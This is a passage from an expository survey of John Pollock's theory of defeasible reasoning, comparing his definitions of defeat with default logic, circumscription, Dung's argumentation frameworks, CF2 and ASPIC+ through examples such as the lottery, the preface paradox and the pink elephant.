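Kyburg disagreed, as did David Etherington, Sarit Kraus and Donald Perlis, who all held that it is reasonable to conclude of any individual ticket that it will lose. Kyburg avoided the contradiction by denying that someone who may accept each of several claims may also accept them all together. Etherington and colleagues stopped the reasoner from considering all the tickets at once. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* also supports concluding that an individual ticket will lose, on the grounds that someone who buys one should go about ordinary life as if it will not win.

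Pollock replied with an argument about buying tickets. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar, the prize is a billion dollars and the chance of winning is one in a million. The ticket is worth a thousand dollars on average, so buying it is rational. But if somebody were justified in believing that the ticket would definitely lose, buying it at any price would be irrational for them. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing this.

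A similar argument also counts against beliefs that Pollock wanted to keep. Someone who believes that Tweety flies, because most birds do, should still pay a dollar for a bet that returns a billion if Tweety does not fly. If willingness to take such a bet shows that a person is not justified in believing that a ticket will lose, it shows the same about the belief that Tweety flies. A defender of Kyburg can say that both beliefs are reasonable and that people should price bets using probabilities rather than beliefs.

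Withholding belief also causes problems outside lotteries. Doerpmund uses David Poole's example, in which every bird belongs to one of a list of kinds, and every kind is exceptional in some way. Emus and penguins do not fly, hummingbirds are unusually small, and so on. If Tweety were normal in all these respects, he would belong to none of the kinds. So in some extensions he is an emu, and a skeptical reasoner cannot conclude that he flies. Doerpmund thinks that in Pollock's theory the reasoner could still conclude this from "most birds fly". But the reasons for expecting Tweety to fly, to be of normal size and so on support conclusions that cannot all be true. If those reasons are equally good, they defeat one another as the reasons about lottery tickets do.

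Kevin Korb argued in 1992 that one can turn almost any uncertain question into a lottery. Suppose that Tweety has a 90% chance of flying, and that we divide the possibilities into 1,000 equally likely ones, with Tweety flying in 900 of them. Collective defeat prevents the reasoner from ruling out any of the 1,000, so the reasoner cannot believe that Tweety flies, because that would rule out the 100 in which he does not. Doerpmund rejects this argument because collective defeat requires a minimal inconsistent set. If the reasoner already believes that Tweety flies, that belief rules out the 100, and only the other 900 form a lottery.

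Doerpmund then gives a different argument for a similar conclusion. The reasoner has a good reason to reject each of the 900 possibilities in which Tweety flies. If 899 of them are false, the chance that he flies falls from 90% to about 1%. In Pollock's theory, more specific information that lowers a probability is an undercutting defeater. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin blocks the inference from "most birds fly". The 899 rejections would also block the inference that he flies, and the same would happen to any conclusion that is less than certain. Doerpmund notes that an obvious repair is to prevent the reasoner from combining the 899 rejections, since the chance that all of them are correct is only about 10%. But Pollock needed to combine conclusions in this way to solve the preface paradox, a puzzle about an author who believes each claim in a book but expects some of them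 to be false. Pollock could also object to the artificial possibilities, because his version of the statistical syllogism applies only to "projectible" properties, roughly those that support inductive generalization. Doerpmund sets this condition aside. The condition would not help with Poole's birds, whose properties are ordinary.

### A lottery described in a newspaper

So far the description of the lottery has been a given fact, but people usually have only a defeasible reason to believe it, such as a newspaper report. Suppose a reader infers from the report that the lottery is fair and has one winner among a million tickets, and then infers for each ticket that it will lose. If every ticket loses, the description is false, so the reader has an argument from the description to its denial. Pollock called this a paradox of defeasible reasoning, since people obviously can learn about real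 lotteries from newspapers.

Under the earlier rule, which lacks the self-defeat clause, the description and its denial provisionally defeat each other, so the reader is no longer justified in believing the description. With the clause, the denial is defeated outright because it rests on the description it rebuts. The reader can then believe the description while still withholding belief about the individual tickets.

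Default logic also gives Pollock's verdict, since all million extensions include the description. The defaults about tickets have the description as their prerequisite, so no extension can contain their conclusions without it.

Circumscription does not imply that the newspaper's description of the lottery is true, because the description is false in some minimal models. Let ab₀ mean that the newspaper report is abnormal, and let abᵢ mean that ticket i is abnormal. In some minimal models, the description is true, one ticket wins and only that ticket is abnormal. In others, the description is false and only ab₀ holds. The axiom for each ticket i is "if the description is true and ticket i is not abnormal, ticket i loses", which is automatically satisfied when the description is false.

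The same thing happens in more ordinary cases. In an example from *Self-Defeating Arguments*, someone sees a number of birds fly, infers that most birds fly, and infers from this that Tweety can fly. If the reasoner then learns that Tweety has a broken wing, they should give up only the last conclusion. Suppose they write both inferences as axioms with abnormality clauses and add the fact that Tweety cannot fly. In one minimal model Tweety is an abnormal bird, but in another the induction is abnormal, so the reasoner also loses "most birds fly".

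Defenders of circumscription can reply that Pollock, who said his criticisms should apply to all varieties of the method, did not discuss prioritized circumscription. This variety, which McCarthy and Vladimir Lifschitz developed in the 1980s, minimizes some abnormalities before others. Minimizing ab₀ first leaves only models in which the newspaper report is normal and its description therefore true, without favoring any ticket over the others. Giving the induction priority over the inference about Tweety likewise preserves the conclusion that most birds fly.

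But someone has to choose the priorities. In both examples, the right choice is to protect the earlier inference from the later one, and that information is in the structure of the argument, not in the axioms. The next case shows that this choice is not always right, at least by Pollock's standards.

### The pink elephant

People generally tell the truth, so when Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, we have a reason to believe that it does. Its looking pink is a reason to believe that it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If the elephant is pink, his report is no longer a good reason to believe that it looks pink, so the argument's conclusion undercuts its first inference.

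Pollock holds that nobody should believe, on this evidence, that the elephant looks pink, but his rule with the self-defeat clause leads to that belief. The final step, that Robert's report is no guide, is self-defeating and therefore defeated outright. Nothing else opposes the earlier steps, so the reasoner believes that the elephant looks pink and is pink, but rejects what follows deductively from this. Without the clause, all the steps after Robert's report would be provisionally defeated, as Pollock wanted. The clause therefore causes the failure here, although it gave the intended results for the train and the newspaper's lottery.

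Prakken and Horty show that the failure can affect other conclusions. In their example, a witness named John says that he is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim. Under the rule with the clause, a reasoner believes both statements.

Pollock first tried to fix this in 1991 by adding "indirect defeat", in which the other premises of a self-defeating argument jointly defeat the step that the argument attacks. In the elephant case, the information about Robert's unreliability would defeat the inference that the elephant looks pink. He had to add more definitions to handle further examples, and by 1994 he thought such restrictions were becoming "increasingly ad hoc".

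To see what happens in default logic, let P be Robert's report, Q "the elephant looks pink", R "the elephant is pink" and U "Robert's report is no guide to how the elephant looks". The facts are P and R ⊃ U, and there are two defaults:

- d₁: P : ¬U / Q
- d₂: Q : R / R

As in the Nixon example, there are four candidates for an extension.

| Candidate: the facts plus | Defaults that pass the test | What the facts and those defaults give | Extension? |
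|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | Q, R and U | no |
| Q | both | Q, R and U | no |
| R, and so U | d₂ | the facts only, since d₂ needs Q | no |
| Q and R, and so U | d₂ | the facts only, since d₂ needs Q | no |

No candidate extension reproduces itself, so this theory, like the earlier single-default example, has no extension. Depending on how one defines skeptical reasoning when there is no extension, either everything follows or nothing does, not even that Robert spoke. Pollock called this a "fairly clear counterexample to default logic".

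Under circumscription, it does not follow that the elephant looks pink (Q), which is the result Pollock wanted. There are two kinds of minimal model. In one, the inference from Robert's report is abnormal, and Q need not hold. In the other, Q holds, and the inference from the elephant's look to its color is abnormal. But if the reasoner gives priority to the earlier inference, as in the newspaper case, only the second kind remains, and the reasoner concludes that the elephant looks pink but is not pink.

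Several variants of default logic have extensions here. In Witold Łukaszewicz's variant, as Brewka and colleagues describe it, a default applies only if its conclusion does not contradict the justification of any default already applied. The reasoner applies d₁, concludes Q and records the justification ¬U. Applying d₂ would add R and therefore U, which contradicts ¬U, so d₂ is blocked. The only modified extension contains the facts and Q. The reasoner believes that the elephant looks pink but has no opinion about whether it is pink. Variants that require all the justifications to be consistent together give the same result. These variants guarantee an extension but do not give Pollock's verdict.

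Well-founded versions of default logic do give this result. They apply Reiter's operator Γ twice at each stage and take the smallest set that this double step leaves unchanged. When Γ is applied to the facts, it gives Q, R and U. That larger set blocks d₁, so the second application gives only the facts. The reasoner therefore keeps P and does not accept Q. But the basic well-founded version fails the test of the train. There the first application produces both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", and with them every sentence of the language. That set blocks all the defaults, including the one about the timetable, so the reasoner is left with only the facts. Pollock's original rule fails in the same way.

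The table shows what each theory implies without the repairs to default logic and circumscription. "Yes" means the reasoner accepts the claim, and "no" means the reasoner withholds belief.

| Claim | Pollock's verdict | Skeptical default logic | Circumscription | Earlier rule | Earlier rule with self-defeat clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining (Smith against Jones) | no | no | no | no | no |
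| Nixon was politically extreme | no (implied by his graphs) | yes | yes | no | no |
| A train leaves at nine | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A given ticket will lose | no | no | no | no | no |
| The newspaper's description of the lottery is true | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| The elephant looks pink | no | no extension | no | no | yes |

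## Pollock's 1994 definition of defeat and the objections to it

Pollock's earlier rule labelled both of the conflicting weather reports "provisionally defeated", which did not record that they cannot both be accepted. Default logic and circumscription record this by putting the reports in separate extensions or models. In 1994 Pollock borrowed this idea and applied it to his inference graphs.

### Status assignments

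A partial status assignment labels some or all of the steps in a graph "defeated" or "undefeated", subject to three conditions:

1. It labels a step undefeated if nothing in the graph defeats that step or any step behind it.
2. It labels a step undefeated if and only if it labels all the steps that this one directly rests on undefeated, and all its defeaters defeated.
3. It labels a step defeated if and only if it labels at least one of the steps that this one directly rests on defeated, or at least one of its defeaters undefeated.

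A partial status assignment is a status assignment if no other partial status assignment contains all its labels and more. A step is undefeated if every status assignment labels it undefeated, and otherwise it is defeated. It is defeated outright if no status assignment labels it undefeated, and provisionally if some but not all do.

The disagreement between Smith and Jones gives two status assignments, one for each witness. The argument against the train needs both reports, so it is defeated in both assignments, while the conclusion from the timetable is undefeated in both. The newspaper's lottery gives a million assignments. In each, the argument about a different ticket is defeated and the description of the lottery is undefeated. The definition doesn't need a special clause for self-defeating arguments in either case.

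In the pink elephant example, by contrast, no assignment can label any of the three steps, "the elephant looks pink", "the elephant is pink" and "Robert's report is no guide". If an assignment labels the first step undefeated, it must label the other two undefeated as well. But the third step defeats the first, so the first must be defeated. If an assignment instead labels the first step defeated, the other two are also defeated. The first step's only defeater is then defeated, so the first must be undefeated. The only status assignment therefore covers just the information given at the start. The three steps are defeated, as Pollock wanted, because no assignment labels them undefeated.

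Pollock first tried a version that required a label for every step. The elephant example has no status assignment under that version, just as it has no extension in default logic. He therefore allowed an assignment to leave steps unlabeled, but only where this is unavoidable.

Pollock seems to have missed a side effect of the gaps. He listed as a consequence of the definition that a step is undefeated if the steps it rests on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated outright. The elephant example contradicts this, because the only defeater of "the elephant looks pink" is defeated outright, yet that step is defeated too. An unlabeled step can still prevent other steps from being undefeated. Prakken and Horty regard this as an improvement, because a reasoner no longer believes what John says about the suspect once John has said that he himself is not credible.

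Trying every possible labeling of a large graph would take far too long, so OSCAR fills in all the labels that the conditions force. It guesses only where a step is still unlabeled, and discards guesses that lead to a contradiction.

### The preface paradox

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each of them. But a long book almost certainly contains a mistake, as authors often admit in the preface. If at least one claim is false and all the others are true, that one must be false. The same argument works against each claim, so it seems that the claims defeat one another, as the beliefs about lottery tickets do, and that the author should believe nothing in the book.

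Pollock thought this argument, if it worked, would undermine nearly all defeasible reasoning. If color vision is 99.9% reliable, the chance that 10,000 independent color judgments include at least one mistake is over 99.99%. That is a prima facie reason to believe that they include a mistake. Every color judgment belongs to some such set of 10,000, so nobody would be justified in believing that anything is red.

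Pollock's solution uses the rule that more specific information undercuts a statistical inference if it lowers the probability. The argument against the last color judgment assumes that the other 9,999 are right. On that assumption, the chance that the set contains a mistake is only the chance that the last judgment is wrong, which is 0.1%. The assumption therefore undercuts the inference that the set contains a mistake, and the argument against the last judgment fails. In the lottery, assuming that the other 999,999 tickets lose does not weaken the belief that some ticket wins, because the description of the lottery includes a winner. Pollock calls the beliefs about tickets negatively relevant to one another because the truth of some makes the others less likely, whereas claims in a book are independent or support one another.

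Pollock used a graph with only three claims to show that the new definition gives this result. Each pair of claims, taken together, undercuts the inference that the book contains a mistake. Each pair also combines with that inference to rebut the third claim. There are three possibilities to check:

- **One claim is defeated.** The other two are undefeated, so they undercut the inference that there is a mistake. Nothing is then left to defeat the first claim, so it is undefeated after all.
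- **Two or more claims are defeated.** The argument against any one of them needs another that is defeated, so it fails, and the claim is undefeated after all.
- **No claim is defeated.** The inference that there is a mistake is defeated, and all the conditions hold.

Only the last possibility gives a status assignment, so all three claims and their conjunction are undefeated. Pollock accepted that the author is therefore justified in believing that the whole book is free of error, even though books of that kind usually contain some. He explained in a footnote that the statistic concerns books of a general type. Applying it to this particular book requires a further defeasible inference, and the author's justified belief in every claim defeats that inference. He concluded that the probability of a falsehood in this book is zero.

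This is hard to accept for the color judgments. The chance that all 10,000 are right is about 1 in 22,000, so an even-money bet that at least one is wrong would be almost sure to win. Yet Pollock's own argument about buying lottery tickets implies that someone justified in believing that all of them are right should refuse the bet.

In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), Pollock defended the general principle behind the result, that a conjunction is as well justified as its least justified part. The alternative is to lower the degree of justification with each added claim, as probabilities fall when independent claims are combined. But "P and P" deserves no reduction, and neither does any other conjunction of two logically equivalent claims. In first-order logic no algorithm can always detect equivalence, so a reasoner could not compute the right reduction in general.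 This is a good objection to an exact formula for all cases, but it does not establish that the reduction should always be zero, since in some cases, such as 10,000 independent color judgments, the reduction can be calculated in one line.

### A lottery that sometimes has no winner

In a 1997 paper, Doerpmund attacked the solution with a lottery in which one draw in a hundred has no winning ticket. The statistical syllogism gives a 99% reason to believe that some ticket will win. As in an ordinary lottery, the beliefs that individual tickets will lose are negatively relevant to one another, because the more tickets lose, the more likely each remaining one is to win. Pollock's diagnosis therefore implies collective defeat, so the reasoner withholds belief about each ticket.

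His definition gives a different result. If all the tickets but one lose, either the last one wins (prior chance about one in a million) or the draw has no winner (prior chance one in a hundred), so the chance that the draw has a winner falls from 99% to about 0.01%. That is an undercutting defeater, and the graph has the same structure as the preface graph. The reasoner concludes that every ticket will lose, which is false in 99 draws out of 100.

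The requirement that properties be projectible does not make the solution work here. The lottery paradox already assumes that the statistical syllogism applies to "this ticket will lose". If it did not apply to "some ticket will win", the reasoner would have no reason to expect a winner, and there would be no argument against the belief that every ticket loses. Comparing the strengths of the arguments does not help either, since the reason to expect any given ticket to lose is stronger than 99%.

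The objection therefore succeeds against Pollock's account of how the two paradoxes differ. Collective defeat depends on whether assuming that all the other claims are true weakens the reason for thinking that the claims cannot all be true, and negative relevance does not ensure collective defeat.

### Dung's framework

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a framework in which all these theories can be compared. Dung ignored the internal structure of arguments and recorded only the arguments and which ones attack which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Dung then defined several kinds of acceptable set. In all of them, no member may attack itself or another member.

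| Kind of set | Further requirement | Corresponding theory |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends | Pollock's 1987 theory, if no argument is self-defeating |
| Preferred | defends all its members, and no larger acceptable set that does so contains it | Pollock's 1994 theory |
| Stable | attacks every argument outside it | Reiter's default logic |

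Dung proved the result about the 1987 theory. Prakken and Horty report that Hadassa Jakobovits and Dirk Vermeir proved the result about the 1994 theory in 1999.

The framework explains why default logic has no extension in the case of the pink elephant. Robert's report leads to three arguments, with the conclusions "it looks pink", "it is pink" and "the report is no guide". The third attacks the inference from the report. All three arguments contain that inference, so the third attacks them all, including itself. It therefore cannot belong to an acceptable set, and no other argument attacks it. A stable set must attack every argument outside it, so there is no stable set. A preferred set need not settle the status of every argument, and the only one here contains just the given information.

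Pollock's definition can be restated in terms of defeat between whole arguments, as in his earlier work, although he wrote in a 1994 footnote that he saw "no way to recast the present analysis" in those terms. Each step, together with everything it rests on, counts as one argument, and one argument attacks another if its last step defeats any step of the other. A step is undefeated only if everything it rests on is undefeated too, so Pollock's second and third conditions reduce to conditions on attackers. An argument is undefeated if and only if all its attackers are defeated, and defeated if and only if at least one attacker is undefeated.

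### A contradiction that still spreads

Pollock's new definition stops Smith and Jones from casting doubt on the train because, in each status assignment, one of their reports is defeated. In *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems* (2005), Caminada constructed a case in which neither of two conflicting reports is defeated. John says that someone has put sugar in a drink, and Mary says that nobody has. John also says that he is unreliable, and Mary says the same of herself. A weather forecaster predicts rain.

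John's statement about himself undermines its own support, as in the elephant case, so it has no label. It also undercuts his statement about the sugar, which therefore cannot be labeled undefeated. That statement cannot be labeled defeated either, because only an undefeated step can defeat another. The same holds for Mary, so both statements about the sugar remain unlabeled, as does the argument that combines them into a contradiction and derives "it will not rain". This argument rebuts the forecast, which therefore also stays unlabeled and counts as defeated.

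The forecast was an arbitrary example, so the reasoner loses all its defeasible conclusions. Caminada pointed out that a malicious person could disable a robot using Pollock's theory by telling it a few such sentences. Default logic does no better, because the two statements about unreliability leave it with no extension.

Caminada's repair removes every argument whose steps contradict one another before working out which arguments are acceptable. This removes the argument against the forecast but keeps the elephant argument, whose steps are consistent, since an elephant can look pink and be pink even if Robert's report is no guide to how it looks. Removing all self-defeating arguments instead would repeat the mistake of Pollock's earlier rule. Caminada proved that, with this repair, the accepted conclusions are consistent and include everything that follows from them by the strict rules.

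Caminada also criticized Pollock for testing his definition on examples without proving that it satisfied any general requirement, such as that a conflict between two arguments must never affect an unrelated one. The case of John and Mary supports this criticism because it combines two kinds of example that Pollock had handled separately.

### Circles of witnesses

In an example from Pollock's 1994 paper, Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robertson is, and Robertson says that Jones is. Smith also says that it is raining. Pollock held that it should make no difference whether such a circle of accusations has an odd or an even number of members. In his example, whether there are three witnesses or four, the listener does not believe that it is raining, even though nobody contradicts Smith about the weather.

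In *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation*, Baroni and Giacomin added a conflict of that kind and found a difference. In Prakken and Horty's version, Albert and Bob each say that the other is unreliable. Albert also says that the suspect hit the victim, while Donald, whom nobody has called unreliable, says that the suspect did not. This example has three status assignments.

| Accusation that stands | Albert on the suspect | Donald on the suspect |
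|---|---|---|
| Albert's, against Bob | undefeated | defeated |
| Albert's, against Bob | defeated | undefeated |
| Bob's, against Albert | defeated | undefeated |

Neither statement about the suspect is undefeated in all three, so the listener believes neither.

Now suppose Albert accuses Bob, Bob accuses Carole, and Carole accuses Albert. If Albert's accusation is undefeated, Bob's is defeated, so Carole's is undefeated, and then Albert's is defeated. If Albert's accusation is defeated, the same reasoning makes it undefeated. None of the accusations can therefore have a label. Albert's statement about the suspect cannot be undefeated, because Carole's accusation against him is not defeated. It can be defeated if Donald's statement is undefeated, and this is consistent with all the conditions. The only status assignment therefore labels Donald's statement undefeated. The listener, who was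 in doubt about the suspect before Carole was added, now believes that he did not hit the victim, although Carole said nothing about him.

In *SCC-recursiveness*, Baroni, Giacomin and Guida (2005) developed a general method that allows a different treatment. It divides the arguments into groups whose members attack one another directly or through a chain, and works through the groups in the direction of the attacks. One version, CF2, selects as many arguments as possible from each group without including any two that conflict. Gaggl and Woltran (2013) list its equal treatment of odd and even circles among its merits. For the three witnesses, CF2 can select any one of the accusations. If it selects Albert's or Bob's, either Albert or Donald may be right about the suspect. If it selects Carole's, only Donald's statement remains. The listener therefore believes neither Albert nor Donald about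 the suspect, as with two witnesses.

By Pollock's standards, CF2 gets the elephant case wrong. The argument that Robert's report is no guide forms a group of its own, and CF2 cannot select it because it attacks itself. Unselected arguments have no effect on later groups, so CF2 accepts that the elephant looks pink. Baroni and Giacomin count the treatment of self-defeating arguments as one of CF2's strengths, but the same result in the elephant case led Pollock to abandon his earlier rule.

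Pollock came to agree that treating odd and even circles differently was a mistake, and in *A Recursive Semantics for Defeasible Reasoning* (2009) he replaced his definition. The new theory, which he called critical-link semantics, evaluates a step in a loop after cutting the links through which the step would affect its own status. Bench-Capon's *Dilemmas and Paradoxes* traces the idea to one of Pollock's earlier articles.

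Bench-Capon thinks no repair was necessary. On this view, an even circle is a dilemma in which a listener can consistently side with Albert or with Bob. An odd circle is a paradox like "this sentence is false", because trusting any member leads to distrusting that same person. Nothing the members say should count, so an outsider whom they contradict should be believed. Bench-Capon presents this as an argument rather than a proof, and suggests that a background in law, where a court must decide for one side, may have shaped the intuition behind it.

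The defense works best for Bench-Capon's own examples, in which each speaker says that the next speaker's statement is false. With three speakers, no assignment of truth and falsehood to their statements is consistent. Accusations of unreliability, however, can be consistent. Albert, Bob and Carole may all be unreliable and their accusations all true, since unreliable people sometimes tell the truth. Albert may also be the only reliable one. The listener therefore still has some reason to take his word about the suspect seriously, and the objection to Pollock's 1994 definition still holds in this case.

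### Later argumentation systems

Researchers have kept more of Pollock's account of arguments than of his definitions of defeat. ASPIC+, a framework that Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others developed, builds arguments from deductive and defeasible rules, as Pollock did. It keeps his distinction between rebutting and undercutting, and allows both only against defeasible steps. It uses Dung's definitions to determine which arguments are acceptable. Prakken and Horty note that ASPIC+ adds attacks on premises, which Pollock left out because he was interested only in what follows defeasibly from consistent information. The usual proof that ASPIC+ gives consistent conclusions assumes that the reasoner has made every possible deductive inference, and Pollock designed OSCAR to work without that assumption.

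Odd circles remain a research problem. Andrews and San Mauro (2025) describe them as a known challenge for Dung's approach and study CF2 and related methods in frameworks with infinitely many arguments. Pollock's idea of warrant also needs such frameworks, because there are infinitely many possible arguments.
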